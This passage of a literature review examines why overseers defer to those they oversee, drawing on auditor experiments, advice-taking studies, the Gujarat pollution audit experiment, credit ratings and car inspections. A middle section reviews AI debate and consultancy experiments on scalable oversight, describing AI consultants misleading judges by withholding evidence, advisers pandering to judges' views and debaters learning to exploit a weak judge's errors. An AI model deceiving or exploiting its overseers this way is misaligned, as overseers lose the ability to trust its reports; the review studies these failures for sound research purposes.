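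*Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments* (Burt and Libby, 2021) tested the same idea on internal auditors, who are employees of the company they examine. As predicted, those who identified strongly with their employer judged weaknesses in its controls to be more serious when their professional identity was more prominent.

This is close to cultural capture on a small scale. The experiments concern judgements, though, and an auditor who privately doubts the client may still do nothing about it. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* makes this distinction and lists incentives, circumstances and personal traits among what can stop auditors from acting on their doubts. For example, many participants in Bennett and Hatfield's experiment faced a discrepancy but didn't ask about it.

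### Checking the client's estimate

In most of these tasks the client proposes a number and the auditor accepts or rejects it. *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) found that auditors often work this way in practice. The study helps to explain the experiments, though it relied on documents and interviews with 24 very experienced auditors rather than an experiment of its own. It looked at complex estimates, such as the value of an asset that rarely trades, and found that auditors mostly checked management's model step by step instead of building their own.

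A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong even when the auditor does every step carefully. Suppose an asset will pay $10 million next year, and management assumes that the payment will grow by 4 percent a year and discounts it at 8 percent. The standard formula divides the first payment by the difference between the two rates, which gives $250 million. The auditor considers growth of 2 to 4 percent and a discount rate of 8 to 10 percent reasonable. She checks each assumption, finds it within its range, and approves the total. If she had built her own model with the middle of each range, 3 and 9 percent, she would have arrived at about $167 million. Management's figure is 50 percent higher.

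Because the auditor starts from management's model, she sees the choices management made and may never consider the alternatives, just as an inspector who has never heard of fatigue testing wouldn't think to ask for it. This gives the firm an advantage regardless of how she feels about it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested one possible remedy in their experiment with professional auditors by having half of them value the item before seeing the company's proposal. The order had no significant effect on approvals, but these were short written cases with no elaborate model to work through. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, had more success by changing how auditors think. After their intervention, auditors made more use of contradictory information from other parts of the audit and were better at identifying unreasonable estimates.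 Further analysis suggested that they were thinking differently and not simply working harder.

### Loyalty to other auditors

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that objectivity was "psychologically impossible" for auditors under existing arrangements. Ronald King objected that auditors have ties to their colleagues and their profession that could offset their ties to the client. King (2000), *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, a draft of an article published in 2002, reports an experiment with 44 pairs of students.

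In each round, one student (the "manager") chose to take a low, middle or high share of investors' money. At the same time, the other (the "auditor") guessed which share the manager would take. The higher the guess, the more the audit cost and the more likely it was to catch the manager. If the audit missed the theft, the auditor might owe damages, which grew with the amount taken. An auditor who guessed "low" was therefore trusting the manager, and a manager facing a trusting auditor earned most by taking the high share. Auditors found out what their managers had done only after 18 or 19 rounds.

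King let some managers send a message promising to take the low share. These managers could first build up a good record in five practice rounds where both players earned a flat amount. King also made some auditors into a team, with name tags, a team name and a quiz to solve together. These auditors knew that the name of the member with the highest damages would be posted on the board.

| Manager could send promises | Auditors formed a team | Auditor trusted | Manager took low share | Manager took high share |
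|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| No | Yes | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Yes | Yes | 48% | 25% | 51% |

Promises raised trust from 42 to 68 percent but did not make managers more honest. Managers in the second setting sent 192 promises and took the low share only 49 times, so they broke at least 143 of them. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one has a known right answer, and the loss from trusting can be calculated. Against the managers' actual choices, King's payoffs imply that an auditor earned about 4.3 points a round by trusting and 6.3 by guessing "middle". Auditors couldn't see those choices during play, but they could see that the promises were not binding and that managers gained from breaking them.

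When auditors belonged to a team, those who received promises trusted in 48 percent of rounds, not significantly different from the 42 percent in the first setting. King concluded that ties among auditors had neutralised the bias. That counts against the claim of impossibility, but belonging to a team did not make auditors more accurate in general. In the third setting they guessed "high" in 49 percent of rounds, while managers took the high share in only 34 percent. By the same calculation, "high" was the worst guess they could make. Investors still gained, because managers stole less when they faced suspicious auditors.

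Two features of the design weaken King's conclusion. The team treatment combined fellowship with the threat of public embarrassment, and the threat may have caused most of the effect. His main tests also count about 200 choices per setting as separate observations, although they came from only 11 auditors. King reports that treating each student as one observation gives the same pattern at lower levels of significance.

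Auditors can also resist pressure without a team. In a study described by Newswise, German auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts when the client pressed them openly than when the pressure was implicit. But when they felt that the pressure was so intense that it compromised their image of themselves as independent professionals, they proposed larger corrections. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2003 experiment with American auditors. In Bennett and Hatfield's study, by contrast, the intimidating controller got neither more nor less cooperation than the polite one. The participants in that study were much more junior and could avoid the controller altogether. Hammersley's 2025 curriculum vitae lists an unpublished paper with Truman Rowley on how intimidation and repetition by clients affect auditors' judgements.

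### Liability, review and reputation

The participants in most of these experiments faced no lawsuit, no senior colleague reading their files, no lasting damage to their reputation and no loss of a valuable client. Some of these omissions should make participants more lenient than practising auditors and others less, so the size of an effect can't be carried over to real audits. The overall rates of approval and rejection can't be carried over either. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's auditors rejected nearly three-quarters of the proposals, whereas real auditors endorse the vast majority of accounts. The cases were deliberately borderline, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All the participants had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. Random assignment does establish that a change of employer or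 controller can alter an auditor's behaviour while the evidence stays the same.

There is some evidence on what the missing safeguards would do. King's auditors were liable for damages, which they learned about only at the end, and promises still misled them. After they saw what their managers had done, trust in the second setting fell from 68 to 47 percent. Real auditors may wait years for such feedback or never get it. Review by a senior colleague depends on what the junior auditor writes down, and Bennett and Hatfield's participants often wrote vaguely about the evidence they had not collected. Concern for reputation could make auditors more suspicious if they fear public blame for missing a fraud, as the posted names in King's experiment suggest, but it could also discourage them from asking questions if they want clients to find them easy to work with.

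## Experiments with judges who know less than their adviser

Most of the auditing experiments had no agreed right answer. Psychologists and AI researchers have run experiments that do have one, in which a judge answers a question after hearing from an adviser who knows more than she does.

### Too little weight on good advice

In the usual design, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise her own. Her weight on the advice is how far she moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the gap between the two. If she first says 100, the adviser says 200, and she settles on 130, that weight is 30 percent.

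Most people revise their estimates too little toward their adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this "egocentric discounting". Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, used people's revised answers to calculate how much weight they gave each opinion, and found the same preference for their own. *Seeking advice*, a later article, describes this as the most consistent finding in the research. Averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually gives the best results, but people combine the two only some of the time.

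A novice should move further than an expert. Suppose the judge's own estimate is typically off by s and the adviser's by e, and that their errors are independent. The weight on advice that minimises her expected squared error is

s² / (s² + e²)

If a judge's estimates are typically off by 0.2 and her adviser's by 0.1, she should give his estimate a weight of 80 percent. If hers are off by 0.3, she should give his 90 percent. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that even a judge who weights an expert's estimate equally with her own is giving it too little weight.

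The advisers in these studies usually had no reason to mislead anyone, so the judges' tendency to discount advice doesn't rule out too much deference to a biased adviser. Suppose the expert's interests also push his figure off by 0.4, and the judge can't tell in which direction. The best weight falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16), or 19 percent. A judge who gives every adviser 30 percent will trust the honest expert too little and the biased one too much. Another chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends the habit of discounting advice on similar grounds. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by listening more, but they brought their habits from a world where trusting too easily can do serious harm.

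### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Telling a judge about her adviser's interests is one way to help her adjust. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Advisers estimated how much money was in a jar of coins and passed their estimates to other participants, whose pay depended on the accuracy of their own guesses. Some advisers had a conflict of interest, and the researchers varied whether the guessers knew about it.

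Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt that a warning gave them moral licence to exaggerate, and they had a strategic reason to exaggerate if they expected guessers to discount their figure. Together, these effects can leave the guesser worse off. In an invented example, an adviser exaggerates by $5 when his interest is secret and by $9 when it is disclosed. A guesser who knows about the interest and subtracts $3 is still $6 too high, while one who doesn't know and believes the adviser is only $5 too high.

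The overseer in Crawford and Sobel's model would have subtracted the full $9, because she knows the size of the bias and expects the firm to allow for her scepticism. The guessers knew there was a bias but had to work out its size.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) looked further into whether disclosing a conflict of interest makes advisers feel freer to give biased advice, and whether they exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect. The one remedy it found was to show listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side, which helped them discount the biased advice. For a regulator, that would mean paying for an unbiased second opinion as well as requiring the firm to declare its interest.

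Not every experiment finds that disclosure backfires. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in laboratory settings that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, disclosure may work by changing the behavior of people who have conflicts of interest. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced doctors' prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law had little effect on drug companies' average payments to doctors, but led the companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Disclosure can therefore backfire but does not always do so, which matters for evaluators of AI models who publish their conflicts of interest.

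### One adviser or two

AI researchers took up the problem because they expect people to have to supervise systems that know more than they do. They compare two arrangements. In "consultancy", a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, while the judge questions him. In "debate", which tests the theory of opposed advisers, two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and so is an inspector who can ask only the firm's engineers.

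In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created an expertise gap by letting the advisers, but not the judge, read a science-fiction story. The judge saw a hard question about the story with two possible answers, the advisers' arguments, and short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies (p = 0.04). When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

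*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story with stronger AI advisers. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges got 60 percent of questions right with no adviser, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent after a debate.

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Right without advice | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
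|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About half | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | About half | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that the more persuasive a consultant was, the less accurate the judge became. Optimising for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer, but in debates it helped the honest side more. If this carries over to oversight, an agency that hears only from the firm will do worse as the firm gets better at presenting its case.

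### How often judges follow a wrong adviser

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants with the wrong answer deceived judges 40 percent of the time. This is the closest these experiments come to a rate of deference, but not all of the 40 percent is deference in the sense used here. If about half the consultants had the right answer, judges must have been right in about 88 percent of those cases for their overall accuracy to be 74 percent. Out of 200 consultancies, they would have sided with an honest consultant 88 times and with a dishonest one 40 times. A judge who sided with her consultant would therefore have been right 69 percent of the time, and agreeing was usually the better choice given what she could see.

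Judges also stated how probable they thought each answer was, and the scoring rule heavily penalized confident mistakes. A judge who gave each answer 50 percent at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. After consultancies with people, judges averaged −1.24, and penalties for extra rounds of questioning account for at most 0.2 of that. These judges were right three times out of four, but they were so confident when wrong that they would have scored better by giving each answer 50 percent at the start. After debates between people, judges averaged −0.89.

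Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong judgment. Only 14 percent of the mistakes in consultancies involved a judge who accepted a consultant's wrong answer without any plausible evidence. Since judges made mistakes in 22 percent of consultancies, that is about 3 percent of all consultancies. In 74 percent of the mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support his answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judge often asked for contrary evidence, but when the consultant gave none, she couldn't tell whether none existed or he was hiding it.

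The judge could not simply hold the missing evidence against the consultant, as models of verifiable evidence recommend, because she didn't know what the story contained. An honest consultant also has no contrary passage to show, so if she treated silence as a sign of dishonesty, she would reject honest consultants too. Most of these mistakes therefore seem to come more from letting one side choose the evidence than from deferring to an expert.

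### Advisers who are usually right

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran about five million model calls on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level science, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy when the researchers assigned which answers to argue for. But they called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has even odds of arguing for a falsehood. For the same reason, such a consultant is a poor stand-in for a competent firm. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judges, debate gave the judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

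Kenton and colleagues also studied cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. It chose correctly on 88 percent of questions about a hidden text, 84 percent of those without one and 71 percent of those with images. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Their trust was usually justified, but their approval was almost no help in identifying which answers were right. An overseer in that position could honestly report that she had examined every case and found the firm reliable, but the public would learn little more from her than from the firm itself.

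When a second model argued the other side, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an adviser is right 88 times in 100, so a judge who always agrees makes 12 mistakes. If a second model helps her catch half of the wrong answers but leads her to reject one in ten of the right ones, she makes about 15 mistakes in total but approves only 6 wrong answers instead of 12. That could be an improvement if she is reviewing pressure vessels, but not if she is reviewing restaurant menus.

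*Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise studies consultants who choose their own answer, and notes that other researchers have criticised assigned consultancy as a benchmark. Assigned consultancy may also understate how persuasive a sincere mistake can be, because models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. When they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's stated outlook rather than the one they had started with, in which case the judge learns nothing from the adviser's expertise.

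### What has held up since 2024

Later experiments moved away from stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9 percent switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a consultancy, compared with 8.6 percent after a debate. These were about 36 percent and 13 percent, respectively, of those who began with the right answer. Switching to a wrong answer is a more telling mistake than guessing wrong about an unread story, because these judges would have done better to ignore the adviser.

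*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, but its results are less impressive than its title suggests. The study collected 507 human judgments on scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as "mirror life". The advisers were instances of Claude Opus 4.5, a current AI model. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after).

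The debate group began below chance, partly because the researchers aimed for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Judges who merely became unsure and guessed would have risen to 50 percent, so some of the 16-point gain may not reflect learning. With only about a hundred judgments per experiment on average, 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. It is also far below the 84 and 88 percent in the story experiments, where judges had certified quotations to rely on. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate because advisers defending the wrong answer could lie more easily.

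The finding that has held up best is that people judge better after hearing two opposed advisers than after hearing one who may be wrong, whether the subject is a story, a pandemic or an obscure technology. Results for AI judges have been less consistent. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate but covers only fields where answers can be verified.

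Carro and colleagues also reviewed work in which AI debaters trained against a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit its errors. An adviser who faces the same overseer many times could also learn to exploit that overseer's errors.

### Whether a more able judge resists better

If ignorance causes deference, more capable judges should follow wrong advisers less often. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to AI judges of different ability. The more capable judges did clearly better after debates, but hardly any better after consultancies. Reasoning ability evidently helped a judge little when the adviser controlled which passages it saw. A regulator might therefore gain more from access to a firm's raw data than from hiring more capable people to read the firm's summaries.

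A judge's ability matters more when it can see the evidence. On questions without a hidden text, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, a small model called Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate. They also read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and found that the judge's own faulty reasoning was the cause in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but that is of limited use to an overseer who can't follow the argument.

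*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far British participants' opinions moved when they discussed policy questions by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The AI models moved opinions further than the human persuaders did, by 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far less knowledgeable participants moved in total. The policy questions also had no right answers, so participants who changed their minds may have had good reason to.

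### No client and no career at stake

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard. No consultant could hire them or take his business elsewhere. Neither money nor career can therefore explain why judges followed wrong consultants 40 percent of the time. The expertise gap and the consultant's control of the evidence were enough to produce many mistakes in his favour. The experiments cannot show how much a client's money would add to these mistakes, because nobody varied it.

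The 40 percent rate does not carry over to audits. The judges knew that one of two answers was right and that the consultant might well be arguing for the wrong one, which should have put them more on guard than an inspector facing a reputable firm. They also had the advantage of learning the right answer after every session. But the judges could never read the story, whereas an inspector with legal powers can demand the whole file.

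## Field evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, auditors usually have clients they could lose. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when a team of economists persuaded the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to remove that risk for some auditors at random.

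### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 to make up for weak government inspections. Plants likely to pollute heavily must hire a certified audit firm each year. The firm's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The scheme has safeguards that look strong on paper: team members need degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can decertify a firm that files inaccurate reports.

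The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the samples. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review. This situation is close to the uninformative equilibrium in the cheap-talk model.

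The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not when or where they would happen. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

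The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise backchecks at a sample of these plants too, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

At the plants that paid their own auditors, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for particulates in chimney gas fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and 7 percent exceeded it. In the backchecks, 19 percent of readings fell in that range and 59 percent exceeded the limit.

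The backchecks did not show the same bunching below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented some readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have bunched there too. The same would be true if industry had captured the rule itself and obtained a limit that most plants could barely meet. The backchecks also showed more very clean plants than the auditors reported, which fits this explanation because an auditor who invents a reading has little reason to make it very low.

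Across all the pollutants, the estimates by Duflo and colleagues imply these figures:

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Under the old system, about 44 readings in every 100 should have failed, and auditors passed about 29 of those. They therefore missed roughly two-thirds of the violations, compared with about one in seven under the reform. (Both shares would be somewhat higher if auditors also reported some violations that the backchecks didn't find.)

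Lack of skill can't explain the difference. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired it. When the researchers allowed for differences in actual pollution by comparing each firm's readings with the backchecks, the gap between the two systems was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

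Some auditors may not have known how dirty a plant was because they hadn't sampled it. But they had the training to find out with a laboratory test. If a plant and its auditor have already agreed on the result, neither gains anything by paying for the test. More training would not have fixed this kind of ignorance, because it resulted from who paid the auditor.

The plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. For one common measure of organic pollution, a tenth of a standard deviation was about 20 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

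The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power or water in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, on the edge of statistical significance, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

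### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and backchecks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the false reporting came from the plants' power to choose their auditors, their control of the auditors' pay, the low fees or the lack of backchecks.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. Backchecks would have less effect if plants could still rehire whichever auditor was most lenient. A randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take samples if the fee doesn't cover them. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when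 an audit was reasonably likely.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other reforms, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. At the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers had also just shown each auditor how the formula scored its first-year readings. Those scores alone could have worried an auditor who hoped for more assignments.

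There is weaker evidence that backchecks had an effect of their own. Once the colleges began checking plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently been backchecked there reported more accurately. Higher pay did not simply make auditors more honest in general, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they audited but were more truthful only at the reformed plants.

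*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems from finance to nursing homes, treats the selection, payment and rotation of auditors as separate choices that a regulator can make. Studies of bond ratings, factory audits and car inspections come closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating one of these choices, although none assigned it at random.

### When only the payer changes

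Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its corporate bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P made the change and no different afterwards. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or had lower credit quality.

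The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, that lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's analysts presumably understood bonds as well in August 1974 as they had in June, so an expertise gap is unlikely to have caused the increase. Moody's was also charging issuers, though, so its ratings cannot be assumed correct, and S&P might have been too strict before. But if S&P was only correcting that, it is hard to see why ratings would have gone up more when the fee was larger.

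A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams at a single rating agency. The team that monitored complex debt securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that had rated them, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had the knowledge to rate the securities more accurately.

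The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that charging issuers for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. The think tank points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. But the order would have been the same if every rating had been two steps too high, and an investor who relied on the top grade would still have been misled.

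Making investors pay doesn't guarantee accurate ratings either. Some investors want high-yielding bonds but must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit from inflated ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Changing who pays should help only if the new payer wants accurate ratings.

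Brands that buy from overseas factories have a clearer interest in accurate audits, because a fire or a child-labour scandal at a supplier can damage them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did.

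The analysis accounts for lasting differences between factories, so the result isn't just due to worse factories having buyers who paid. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that the decision didn't depend on the factory's record. Even so, a buyer who pays for an audit may care more about the result and press for a more thorough one. Nobody independently repeated these audits, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat. The study was also mainly about the auditors themselves, including their training and experience, and included who paid only as a control variable.

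### When customers can go elsewhere

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. The fee is small compared with the later business from a car owner, who may spend more than $2,000 a year on service and repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

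In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this is equivalent to roughly one failure in 80 becoming a pass. The first rival seems to have had a much larger effect than later ones.

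Busy areas differ from quiet ones in many ways, and the garages were not placed at random. Bennett and colleagues therefore examined cases where competition should have little or no effect. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and can't lose customers. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages, did not rise either.

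The inspection rules allowed another test. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before an inspection, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. Inspectors could accept two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. Nearly all the effect of competition was on those older cars.

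The mechanic, who is the overseer here, usually knows far more about the engine than the car's owner does, yet garages still became more lenient when their customers could go elsewhere.

### Auditors with a reputation to lose

The main reply to all this is that an auditor with many clients has a reputation to protect. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a large audit firm has more to lose by hiding one client's problems, because exposure could drive away the others. Suppose an auditor has n other clients, each worth as much as the one asking for a favour. If the chance of exposure is p and exposure would drive away a share f of the others, honesty pays when

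p × f × n > 1

If the chance of exposure is 10 percent and half the other clients would leave after it, the auditor needs more than 20 other clients for honesty to pay. If the chance is 1 percent, it needs more than 200. Size therefore helps only if exposure is likely and other clients would leave because of it. It also helps less if one client is worth much more than the rest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia that fits this last point. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies and found a wider gap between the issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

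In Gujarat, hardly anyone checked the audits, and plants that wanted to pass would have valued an auditor's reputation for leniency. Yet in a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even there. A reputation for accuracy evidently had some value, but not enough to prevent most violations from going unreported. The factory auditors worked for one of the largest companies in their field, which had many clients to lose, and they still found fewer violations when the factory paid. The study covers only that company, so it can't show whether a smaller one would have done worse.

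Competition can also weaken the incentive. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Their results for new garages, which have few established customers to lose, are less clear. Pass rates rose with the number of rivals about four times as steeply at new garages as at established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead a "race to the bottom". But new garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones. The study's estimates imply that new garages became more lenient than established ones only when they had about five close rivals, and the average number was 1.6.

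New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year, penalising fewer than two garages in a hundred. That risk may be too small to outweigh the years of repair income a garage can earn from a satisfied customer.

Randomly assigned auditors can't win clients by doing good work, so they have less reason to improve, as Scholl argues about proposals for AI auditors in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. In Gujarat, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy instead. Frequent reassignment also wastes what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time. But Short and colleagues found that audits recorded fewer violations when someone on the team had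 audited the factory before, so a longer assignment may make the auditor better informed but less strict.

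## Career records of officials who come from or leave for the industry

A patent examiner draws a government salary and can't lose a client by rejecting an application, but she may hope to work for the law firm that filed it. Researchers can't randomly assign future jobs to officials, so they study this influence through career records. They collect decisions from records that name the official responsible, such as patent files and court dockets. They then trace where that person worked before and afterwards using professional registers, online CVs and records released under freedom-of-information law.

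Comparing officials who had different careers is the easiest way to use these records, but the results can mislead. Early studies found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in the industry were more supportive of it. According to *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), Dal Bó objected that the effects of the members' careers and political parties are hard to separate. Officials who leave for industry may also have been more capable or more lenient from the start.

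Comparing one official's decisions about different firms avoids much of this problem. Suppose an examiner grants 60 percent of the applications she handles, and a law firm's success rate is generally 5 percentage points above average. We would expect her to grant about 65 percent of that firm's applications. If she grants 74 percent and the firm later hires her, neither her general leniency nor the firm's general quality explains the extra 9 points. Lack of expertise is also an unlikely explanation, because she has the same training whoever files. But the firm may have happened to send her unusually good applications, so researchers need further tests.

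### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) made this comparison with about 1.02 million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office between 2001 and 2015. They matched examiners' names to the office's public roster of licensed patent practitioners, which lists their employers. Examiners who later became practitioners had handled 7 percent of the applications. Nearly all of these examiners joined law firms, which file applications for inventors.

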